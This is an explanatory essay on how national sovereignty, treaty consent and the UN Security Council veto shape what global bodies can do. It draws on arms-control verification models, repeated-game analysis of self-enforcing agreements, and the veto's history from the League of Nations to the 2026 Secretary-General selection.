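# Do national sovereignty and great-power vetoes limit what a global governance body can do?

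## What do sovereignty, the veto and a "global governance body" mean?

A global governance body is an organisation that states set up by agreement to deal with a problem none of them can manage alone. Membership is open to all or nearly all states. The best known is the United Nations, which was founded in 1945 and has 193 members. Others handle narrower matters such as civil aviation, nuclear inspections or loans to governments in trouble. Unlike a world government, these bodies depend on their member states for money, information and carrying out most of their decisions.

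Sceptics of global governance bodies usually point to two facts to argue that such bodies can never do much. States are sovereign, so in general they may refuse an international rule they dislike. And five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the permanent members) can each block any substantive decision of the UN Security Council, the organ responsible for peace and security. Sceptics are making this argument again about advanced AI because the two leading countries in the field, the United States and China, are both permanent members. But "sovereignty" and "veto" each have more than one meaning, and the sceptics do not all make the same claim.

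### Sovereignty in law

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the core meaning of sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to command, not merely the ability to coerce. Sovereignty also means that foreigners may not interfere in how the sovereign governs. Sovereign states therefore have no higher authority over them, a condition that scholars of international relations call "anarchy", though they don't mean disorder.

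The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, turns this into two rules. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. This equality is only legal. Nauru, for example, has the same right as the United States to sign or refuse a treaty. Under Article 2(7), the UN has no authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. This article restrains the UN, although people sometimes quote it as if it protected states from one another. It has an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to peace.

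Customary law protects states from one another. It grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set out the rule in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for Nicaraguan rebels and the mining of Nicaragua's ports. A state may not coerce another over matters the other is free to decide, such as its political system or foreign policy. The judges acknowledged that breaches were "not infrequent" but still held the rule to be law. They also noted that a state may stop trading with another unless a treaty or other legal duty requires it to continue, so governments can still lawfully apply a fair amount of pressure.

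One passage of the judgment is important for any attempt to control a dangerous technology. The United States had complained that Nicaragua's army was too large. The Court called the complaint irrelevant because, for every state, the only international rules that limit its armaments are those it has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise".

Treaty law applies the same idea. Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent, which Article 35 requires to be in writing. A state that joins must perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26), but a later amendment does not bind a member that does not accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise (Article 40). *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a legal commentary, reports that the lawyers who drafted a parallel convention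 for treaties involving international organisations argued little about the principle of consent and mostly about its consequences and exceptions.

Custom is one exception, since a treaty rule can become customary law and then bind states that never signed the treaty (Article 38). Consent given in advance has a similar effect. Under Article 25 of the Charter, every UN member agrees to carry out the Security Council's decisions, including ones nobody foresaw when it joined. In Resolution 1540, the Council's fifteen members required every UN member to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the other members had no vote.

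A sovereign state can still be bound by international rules. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated the power to accept limits on one's sovereignty as part of being sovereign. Philosophers tend to look at how many policy areas a state still controls. By that measure European Union members have given up some sovereignty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as sovereign over defence but not over trade policy or their currencies. A lawyer would answer that they joined by treaty and can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. Both descriptions are accurate. Under the legal one, international bodies can be very strong if states agree to them.

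### Five levels of authority

Whether a "global body" is possible depends heavily on what the body is supposed to do. Five levels cover most of the range.

1. **Host talks.** The body gives governments a place to meet. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, had created it by consensus.
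2. **Set standards.** The body writes technical or safety norms and hopes that states will adopt them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does this for air travel. A government that will not follow one of its standards can file a notice saying so.
3. **Inspect.** The body sends its own people to look. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons.
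4. **Make binding rules.** The body's decisions oblige its members, and on many subjects that includes members who voted against. The European Union works this way, though it is a regional body and not a global one.
5. **Enforce.** The body can impose costs on a state that disobeys. Under Articles 41 and 42 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council may call on members to cut trade and communications with a country and, if that is not enough, may take military action.

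The UN's two main political organs are at opposite ends of this scale, and governments accepted different voting rules for them in 1945. In the General Assembly, each state has one vote and none has a veto, but the Assembly can only make recommendations on matters of policy. The Security Council can give states orders, and five of its members have a veto.

Political scientists have tried to measure authority of this kind. Hooghe (2017) and co-authors look at who sits on an organisation's bodies, what those bodies may do, how they decide and how far the decisions bind. Zürn, Tokhi and Binder (2021), in *The International Authority Database*, reduce the matter to two quantities. Autonomy is how far an organisation can act without the agreement of each member. It can come from delegation, in which states hand a task to international staff, judges or inspectors, or from pooling, in which states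 decide together by majority and so can outvote one of their number. Bindingness is how far the decisions narrow what a state may do. For each function, such as making rules or monitoring, the score is the geometric mean of the two:

authority = √(autonomy × bindingness), with each quantity running from 0 to 1.

Because the two values are multiplied, a high one cannot make up for a zero. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, has plenty of autonomy in drafting its advice, but nobody is bound to follow it. NATO's decisions bind its members tightly, but all of them must agree first. Neither body has much authority over states on this measure.

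Zürn and colleagues scored 34 organisations, using their legal texts from 1920 to 2013. The average overall score in 2010 was 0.27, with the European Union highest at 0.70 and the UN second at 0.62. By function, and averaged over the whole period, agenda setting scored 0.45, rule making 0.32, enforcement 0.17 and monitoring 0.14. It is surprising that monitoring scored slightly lower than enforcement, because one would expect states to let inspectors in long before they accept punishment. The five levels therefore rank how much a body may do, but states do not necessarily accept them in order. The security organisations in the sample all fell in the bottom quarter. That fits the common view that states guard military matters most closely, but there were only three of them, and the scores measure what the legal texts allow rather than whether governments complied.

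Writers on AI governance use a similar scale. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sorts possible bodies by function, from building consensus on risks through setting safety standards to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. It groups the later functions under "rulemaking and enforcement", but punishing states that break the rules is not among them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, found that proposals for standards, monitoring and verification often use nuclear institutions as a model, and that critics often respond by citing the IAEA's trouble with enforcement.

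### Formal vetoes and vetoes in practice

A formal veto is a written rule that lets one member stop a decision by voting no. Every member has one in bodies that decide by unanimity, such as the summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), while only the permanent members have one in the Security Council. A formal veto works only inside the body whose rules provide for it. For example, China's vote in the Security Council cannot stop eighty other governments from signing a treaty and hiring inspectors, though it would matter if those governments then needed the Council to punish someone.

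A state can have a veto in practice even if it cannot block a vote. Suppose fifty states sign a treaty on a pesticide that drifts across borders, and agree to decide by two-thirds majority, with no vetoes. One of them, Arden, makes 60 per cent of the world's supply. The members vote 44 to 6 to halve production, with Arden voting against. The decision passes and legally binds Arden, but the treaty lets any member leave on six months' notice. Arden gives notice, and six months later it has no obligations under the treaty. The remaining 49 states halve their 40 per cent share, so world output falls by a fifth instead of a half, and by less if Arden's factories expand to fill the gap.

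Belmar, another of the six, makes 1 per cent of the supply. Sovereignty gives it the same right to leave as Arden, but if it left alone, the cut would shrink by only half a percentage point. Arden's right to leave amounts to a veto only because of Arden's size.

Removing the treaty's exit clause would make it harder for Arden to leave, but would not ensure that it complied. Where a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on at least twelve months' notice. Arden could also stay in and stop paying its dues, or go on producing. The other members know this before they vote, so they may well never propose halving production and instead settle on a 15 per cent cut that Arden can accept. No record would then show that Arden had blocked anything, so a count of vetoes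 cast will always understate how much powerful states block.

The other states have some leverage too. If they buy most of Arden's pesticide, they can stop buying it unless a trade treaty prevents this, and that would make leaving expensive for Arden. How strong a veto is in practice depends on how much the state would lose by refusing.

### Three versions of the claim

The IAEA and ICAO exist and the permanent members belong to both, so the sceptics' strongest claim, that no global body is feasible, is false if taken literally. People who make this claim usually mean bodies at the upper levels, and that narrower claim is worth testing. It would gain support if every attempt at a worldwide body with powers to inspect, bind or enforce had collapsed or never been put into practice. It would be refuted for a given level by one lasting body at that level that included the great powers and subjected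 them to the same rules as everyone else.

A more careful version of the claim is that no global body can compel a great power. If "compel" means physical force, this is true by definition, because a great power is a state that others cannot force to comply without losses they could not bear. Nor is the problem limited to great powers. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) observe that international organisations seldom have the power to force any state, and instead change incentives so that states comply of their own accord. The version worth testing is therefore about incentives. Has a great power ever given up something it valued because a body ruled against it, when it would otherwise have carried on? Well-documented cases would count against the claim. Rulings that great powers ignored with little consequence would count for it, especially if weaker states obeyed similar ones. Staying away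 from a proceeding proves little either way, because the test is whether the state changes its behaviour after losing. The United States took no part in the merits phase of the Nicaragua case, and the judges still ruled against it.

The weakest of the three versions is that bodies work only where the great powers already agree. It is the hardest to refute because it allows for any number of successful bodies. Evidence for it would be bodies that start working when the great powers reach agreement and stop when they fall out. Evidence against it would be a body that held a great power to its commitment after that power's interests had changed, one that did its job without a great power as a member, or one whose inspections produced an agreement that had not existed before. Testing the claim requires knowing what the great powers wanted before the body acted, because it becomes untestable if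 their agreement is inferred from the body's success.

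## Why do states resist giving up authority, and when do they cooperate anyway?

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2 per cent of world output. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as a puzzle, because two rivals could in principle agree on whatever balance of power an arms race would produce and save the cost of racing, but they hardly ever do. Governments also turn down deals on trade and the environment that would probably leave all of them better off. Scholars have offered several explanations for these failures, and a well-designed global body could remove some of the obstacles they identify but not others.

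### What governments fear losing

One explanation is that states fear falling behind their rivals. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that because there is no authority above states, each has to protect itself, and so judges a deal partly by how much its rivals gain. Suppose a trade agreement would make one country 2 per cent richer and its rival 6 per cent richer. The rival could spend its extra wealth on weapons. In 1988 Joseph Grieco used this reasoning against scholars who thought that international institutions could make cooperation safe by exposing cheats. He replied that a state might refuse a deal that favoured its rival even if it were certain that everyone would comply.

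Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts that this can happen, but only in the special case where the rival cannot convincingly promise not to exploit its new strength and the two countries cannot adjust the terms, say so that each grows by 4 per cent. Fearon found little sign of such fears in Grieco's own case, the talks between the United States and the European Community on non-tariff trade barriers. Neither side seems to have expected military threats or extortion from the other. Such fears are more plausible between military rivals.

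Some Americans still distrust arms control. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), a hostile history of the subject, blames American idealism for a century of disadvantageous agreements. But a government that cares about its relative position may also have a reason to sign, because a treaty can restrict the other side's best weapons. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three aims that states pursue in negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. The Nixon administration combined all three when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

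Even a state with no rivals gives something up when it makes a commitment. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) calls these losses sovereignty costs. The smallest is an unwelcome outcome in a particular case. A state loses more if an outside court or agency takes over decisions in a whole policy area, and most if outsiders gain a say in how it governs its own people and territory. Delegation increases the potential loss because nobody can foresee everything an independent body will decide. Abbott and Snidal use this to explain why states often prefer "soft" law, which has vaguer rules, weaker obligations or less power for third parties, even though "hard" law would make their promises more believable. That preference would help explain the low authority scores that Zürn and colleagues found.

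Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, raised a separate objection in 1999. He doubted that international organisations could ever be democratic, because citizens have little influence over their own country's foreign policy and would have even less over a body that answers to dozens of governments. He did not conclude that states should stay out of such bodies, but he wanted them to count the loss of democratic control as a disadvantage. This works better as advice than as an explanation of what states do. An autocracy has no popular control to lose, and an elected government may welcome a body that lets it get around its own parliament. The objection affects what states do mainly where a legislature or a referendum can stop a treaty.

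### Why states keep inspectors out

Rivals also refuse arms agreements because they expect each other to cheat in secret. Inspections could expose cheating, but states often reject them. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspector who can tell whether a state is building a banned weapon can usually see other things too. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the same point to the American diplomat Averell Harriman, who had denied that inspectors would spy. Fearon quotes Khrushchev comparing inspectors to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese, which nobody could stop the mouse from going for.

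Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, A and B. B could build a new weapon in secret, and A could respond with an attack, sanctions or weapons of its own. Both would save money if B didn't build the weapon and A gave B better terms in their dispute. B will keep to such a deal only if A is likely enough to catch it cheating.

The share of cheating that A's monitors must catch rises quickly with the value of the weapon, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs B 1 unit a round, has a one-in-ten chance of success each round, and would be worth 100 units if it succeeded. A round of cheating is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9 units on average. If A offers B a reward worth 20 units, which B forfeits if its cheating is exposed, B will hold off when the chance of exposure is at least 9/20, or 45 per cent. The model assumes that everyone sees a successful programme, so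 A's monitors have to catch about 39 per cent of the unsuccessful rounds. If the weapon is worth 200 units, they have to catch about 94 per cent.

State A can sometimes use satellites and spies to check whether state B is complying with a deal, so the deal doesn't need inspectors. Otherwise, B has to let inspectors in. They may learn where B's defences are weak, which makes B easier to attack. Past a certain point, A would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal, and B will not open up that far. A deal is therefore possible only if B can safely open up enough to satisfy A.

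If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the two states in the model could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon. With good enough monitoring, A would learn of any cheating at once and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This assumes that A stays as ready to respond as it was before the deal, which may not be true if it has since closed factories or let its engineers go.

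Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, since the United States had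 other reasons to want Saddam gone, but they explain why a country with nothing for inspectors to find would still obstruct them.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft were harder to track because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers (AI chips, which have both civilian and military users, pose a similar problem). Only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain did not want them. Its stocks of war material had run so low that an inspection would have shown France how little a British promise of protection was worth.

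The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. It later proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor at the exit that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders came to suspect that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

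An independent global inspectorate could help by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state was complying, so that its rival learned nothing else. But the rival would have to trust the inspectorate to report cheating, and the inspected state would have to trust it to keep the rival's spies out. The inspected state has good reason to worry, because US intelligence used UN weapons inspections in the 1990s to spy on Iraq.

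Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very large cases, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending it caused. Some officials may also have used inspection as an excuse. Fearon notes that American officers who disliked the terms of the strategic arms talks around 1970 often complained about monitoring because that was a respectable objection.

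### How firmly do states hold to sovereignty?

The political scientist Stephen Krasner doubted that the principle of sovereignty restrains governments much. In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), he argued that rulers have always violated it when doing so helped them stay in power. In a later article, he added that every major peace treaty since 1648, from Westphalia to Dayton, broke with the model of the sovereign state in some way.

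Krasner sorts breaches of sovereignty by how much choice the weaker party has. A government may voluntarily accept a lender's conditions in a contract that lasts as long as both sides keep to it, or join a human rights convention that binds it whatever the other members do. In other cases, stronger states apply pressure, such as sanctions, or dictate terms, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe.

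Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, admires Krasner's catalogue of violations but objects that Krasner never compares them with the occasions on which states left one another alone. Without that comparison, the catalogue cannot show that states usually ignore sovereignty, just as a long list of burglaries does not show that most people ignore property law. Philpott adds that the rules of sovereignty also determine who counts as a state, a large effect that a count of violations would miss.

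Philpott is right about which standard to use, so Krasner's evidence doesn't measure how often states respect sovereignty. It does show that governments will trade away some of their authority if they get enough in return. The legal right to refuse is therefore less of an obstacle to a global body than what each government would demand for joining. But a government that joined for the benefits has no reason to stay once they end.

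### Agreements that need no enforcer

In a self-enforcing agreement, each party continues to benefit and would be worse off if it broke the agreement, so it complies even though no higher authority will punish violations. The standard way to analyse such agreements is a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Two states each decide in every round whether to build a weapon. A state does best if it builds while the other holds back, and worst if it holds back while the other builds. Both do better if neither builds than if both do. In a single round, building is the better choice for each state no matter what the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if both had held back. If the game continues, each can threaten to build in later rounds once it catches the other cheating.

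How well the threat works depends on patience. Let d be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one, so that at d = 0.5 the next round matters half as much. A government's d is low if it is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last. Suppose that detection takes k rounds, and that both states build for ever afterwards.

Holding back for ever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A cheat gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that. Holding back is worth at least as much as cheating if

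d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Fearon derives the same condition for continuous time, with a detection lag in place of k. With R = 3 and P = 1, these are the lowest values of d at which restraint holds:

| Payoff from cheating | Detection after 1 round | Detection after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| T = 20 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The second row represents a technology that could give a decisive lead. Two states with d = 0.95 could keep an agreement on the lesser weapon even if they took 13 rounds to detect cheating, but they would have to detect it within two rounds to keep an agreement on the decisive one.

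Faster detection can partly replace an outside enforcer. With T = 20 and d = 0.90, restraint fails if detection takes three rounds, because 0.90³ is about 0.73 and the condition requires at least 0.89. An outside enforcer could save the agreement by punishing the cheat, but it would have to lower P from 1 to about −3.3 in every later round. Detection after one round would also save the agreement, without an enforcer, though narrowly, since 0.90 is just above 0.89.

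Cold War history fits this fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union spent six years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections inside Soviet territory. In 1963 they settled for a ban that left out underground tests. Each could easily tell if the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere, and could then resume its own. Satellites later let each side monitor the other's missile silos, as spies and newspapers had let states monitor battleships. An American proposal to freeze missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, a difference Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites.

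Adding an enforcer might even do harm. Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites studies of individual contracts in which outside penalties seem to have crowded out the parties' own reasons for complying. Whether governments behave the same way is uncertain.

Of the many things the model leaves out, the most serious is that the victim may be unable to retaliate. The formula assumes that the cheat's payoff drops to P after detection, but a state that has used its k rounds to gain a decisive lead may be able to prevent that. Fearon makes this point about bargaining power in general, arguing that threats to retaliate lose their force when cheating now leaves the victim weaker later. The T = 20 row therefore probably makes restraint look easier than it would be.

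The model also assumes that detection is certain, raises no false alarms and exposes no other secrets. Real inspectors make mistakes, and states have the reasons already described to keep them out. With more than two states, each may leave the burden of punishment to the others. Payoffs also change in real life. In a later paper, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon models states that arm to deter one another. The expense makes peace less valuable to them, so their neighbours have more to fear and a reason to arm too.

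The victim's losses before detection don't appear in the formula, but they affect whether restraint is worthwhile. With T = 20, mutual restraint, which gives the two states 6 in total, is their best joint result only if the victim's payoff is below −14. If a breakthrough made one country much richer and did little harm to the other, the two would do better to let it go ahead and share the gains.

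### Do good compliance records mean much?

States keep most of their treaty promises, usually without any threat of punishment. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, among others, concluded that enforcement matters much less than people think. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording, governments' lack of means to comply, or social and economic changes outside governments' control. They proposed advice and practical help as the remedy.

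States choose which treaties to join, and they may comply with them because they avoid the ones they would be tempted to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who wants to cut rehearsals attends concerts in two districts, one of which has already made the cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, and she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music.

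The depth of an agreement is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent and value a gain in the next period at 0.95 times the same gain now. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to end the deal for ever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

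The arms treaties of the 1970s were mostly shallow in this sense. The first strategic arms agreement froze American and Soviet launchers at roughly their existing numbers, and the second would have let total warheads grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues argue that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was similarly shallow because most of the cuts came before countries ratified it. In world trade, by contrast, enforcement became stricter as commitments did. The World Trade Organization, which took over in 1995, ended the power of a country that lost a dispute to block the ruling.

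The missile treaty of 1987 is hard to reconcile with this argument, since it abolished a class of weapons and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suggest that the treaty may be shallower than it looks, because the Soviet system that would have built the missiles no longer exists. But the two governments signed it four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, when nobody could count on that happening. Depth is also hard to measure, as Downs and colleagues admit, because it depends on a guess about what states would otherwise have done. Their argument shows that a high compliance rate is weak evidence that deep agreements can work without an enforcer, but not that such agreements always need one.

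They also doubt that most breaches are accidents. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan exceeded the limits deliberately and often in secret. Its cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from reacting to the ones it knew of or suspected. Coe and Vaynman count the naval treaties as a success because nobody could hide an extra battleship, which is compatible with a lot of cheating on tonnage. But the American failure to react is a problem for the lesson about faster detection, because punishment follows detection automatically in the formula, whereas a real government has to decide to act and may prefer not to.

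### Why lasting deals are hard to strike

Fearon argues that patience, which helps states keep agreements in a repeated game, can also make those agreements harder to reach, because states have to choose the terms before they can start to cooperate.

Suppose two treaties are available. Both states prefer either treaty to none, but each has a different favourite. They hold out until one gives in, and in the meantime both bear the cost of having no agreement. A patient state has more reason to hold out, since it would enjoy the better terms for a long time and minds the delay less. If the states do not settle at once, the average delay in Fearon's model is

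g / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − g)),

where g is the gap between the better and the worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In Fearon's example, g is 1, each state loses 5 a year, and r is 10 per cent. The average delay is then one year. If r falls to 2 per cent, it rises to five. These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and the states may settle sooner. Fearon also concedes that theory gives no clear answer once they can split the difference in many ways.

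The early Cold War is Fearon's main example. The superpowers raced to build arms even though both expected to be dealing with each other for decades, a condition under which the standard theory predicts cooperation. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that America's military potential was a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles thought the United States could wait longer than the Soviet Union and would get better terms if it did. The inspection problem was real at the time, but on this reading it was not the main reason talks failed.

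A stalemate may mean that governments expect a treaty to last, since they would be unlikely to fight over terms they expected everyone to ignore. Short or renewable agreements should be easier to reach because less depends on the first set of terms. But states also have less to lose by cheating on these agreements, so they may comply less.

In larger groups, the other states can threaten to go ahead without one that holds out. France and Germany made this threat in the 1980s, during slow talks with Britain over the Single European Act, a treaty to complete the European common market. The threat works on states that the others can do without. In the pesticide example, the other members could use it against Belmar, a tiny producer, but not against Arden, which can hold out for as long as it can tolerate having no agreement.

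## How does the Security Council veto work, and why was it created?

In 1945, the founders of the United Nations decided that the organisation could not do without five states, and they gave each of them a written right to block decisions. This right comes from a phrase in the Charter's voting rules for the Security Council, although the Charter never uses the word "veto".

### The voting rule

The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, a procedural decision needs nine votes from any members. A decision on anything else needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A non-procedural draft resolution with fourteen votes in favour therefore fails if the one vote against comes from France, a permanent member, but passes if it comes from Denmark,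 an elected member.

Article 25 makes the Council's decisions binding, so nine governments can create a legal duty for all 193 UN members. Many resolutions only make recommendations, which create no such duty. A binding decision also applies to the permanent members, but any of them could have vetoed it.

The veto's reach depends on which matters count as procedural. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official record of Council practice up to 1954, lists several that members treated as procedural without argument, such as adding an item to the agenda or adjourning a meeting. A permanent member cannot veto a Council discussion of its own conduct.

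A permanent member can also use its veto to block fact-finding. In May 1948 nine of the Council's then eleven members voted to set up a sub-committee to hear evidence about the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union argued that this was not a procedural matter because the sub-committee would amount to an investigation. It voted no twice, first to stop the Council from classing the question as procedural and then to defeat the proposal itself. Diplomats call this a double veto. It doesn't always work, as the Nationalist government, which still held China's seat, found in September 1950 when it tried to block an invitation to a representative of Communist China. The Council's British president ruled the matter procedural despite China's negative vote, and the Council let the ruling stand.

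A permanent member can abstain to keep its distance from a decision without blocking it, although "concurring votes", read literally, would require all five to vote yes. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, trace how the Council came to accept this. In April 1946 the Soviet representative noted that his vote against a draft on Spain "would make its adoption impossible", and abstained so that it could pass. Other permanent members did the same in dozens of later votes, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice as settled. In December 1973 the Council adopted a resolution without a yes vote from any permanent member, as four abstained and China did not take part. Being absent does not block a resolution either. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and could not stop the resolutions that sent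 forces to defend South Korea.

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, so in principle a permanent member sometimes loses its veto. The rule does not apply to sanctions or force under Chapter VII, and governments can often avoid it by calling a conflict a "situation" rather than a "dispute". Council members have seldom insisted that a party abstain. In February 2022, Russia voted against a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, and the Council counted the vote as a veto.

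### Amendments and the choice of Secretary-General

Each permanent member can also block any change to these rules. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly, and then two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members, must ratify it. A permanent member can therefore block an amendment without voting against it, by not ratifying it. Article 109 allows for a conference to review the whole Charter. No single state can veto the calling of a conference, but its proposals would need the same ratifications.

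The five permanent members sometimes accept changes they did not initially support. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. China was the only permanent member to vote in favour, but all five had ratified the amendment by 1965. It added elected seats and did not change the veto.

Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali that the other fourteen Council members supported.

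The 2026 selection shows how this works without a formal veto. The Council holds straw polls, secret and informal ballots in which each member marks every candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". In some rounds the permanent members use ballots of a different colour. These are the leaked results for the four leading candidates in the tenth poll, on 30 November, as given in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026):

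| Candidate | Encouraged | Discouraged | Permanent members among the discouraging votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan would have enough support if the Council required only nine votes. She had nine encouraging votes in September, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), and has since gained two more. But The Straits Times' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026) reported that two permanent members opposed her on 20 November, and two opposed her again ten days later. Opposition can soften. Three permanent members discouraged Nusseibeh on 20 November, but only one did on the 30th. As of 4 December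 the Council had not agreed on anyone, and António Guterres's term ends on 31 December. If Grynspan withdraws, her case will not appear in any list of vetoes.

### From the League to San Francisco

The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, gave far more states a veto. Its Covenant required all members present to agree to almost every decision. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts up to 15 vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly.

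Whether a state could veto action against itself depended on which article of the League of Nations Covenant the complaint came under. Under Article XI, which covered most disputes, the parties' own votes counted, so in October 1931 Japan could block a Council resolution calling on it to withdraw its troops in Manchuria. China later brought its complaint under Article XV, where the parties' votes did not count, and Japan could not block the report that the Assembly adopted against it in 1933. Japan left the League instead of complying, and kept Manchuria.

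Germany announced later that year that it would leave, and Italy followed in 1937. The United States had never joined, because its Senate refused to approve the Covenant. In December 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and James reports that Stalin recalled the expulsion when he insisted on a broad veto in the new organisation.

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted a plan for that organisation in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. They could not agree whether a great power should vote on a dispute it was involved in. Stettinius, the American diplomat who led the talks, noted in his diary that the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, seemed ready to yield on everything except voting.

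The Americans wanted a veto too. In a paper before the Yalta conference, the U.S. State Department recommended that a party to a dispute should lose its veto while the Council tried to settle the matter peacefully, but that any action should need the agreement of all the permanent members. Among the benefits, the department listed that American forces could not be used without American consent. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin accepted a formula along these lines at Yalta in February 1945. Procedural decisions would need seven of the Council's eleven votes. Other decisions would need seven votes including those of all the permanent members, except that parties to a dispute would abstain from votes on settling it peacefully.

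Fifty states met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to write the Charter, and about twenty of them wanted to narrow the veto. Their best-known spokesman was the Australian foreign minister, Herbert Evatt. He accepted that the great powers could not be made to fight, so he was willing to let them veto military action and sanctions. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he told reporters, as quoted in Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*.

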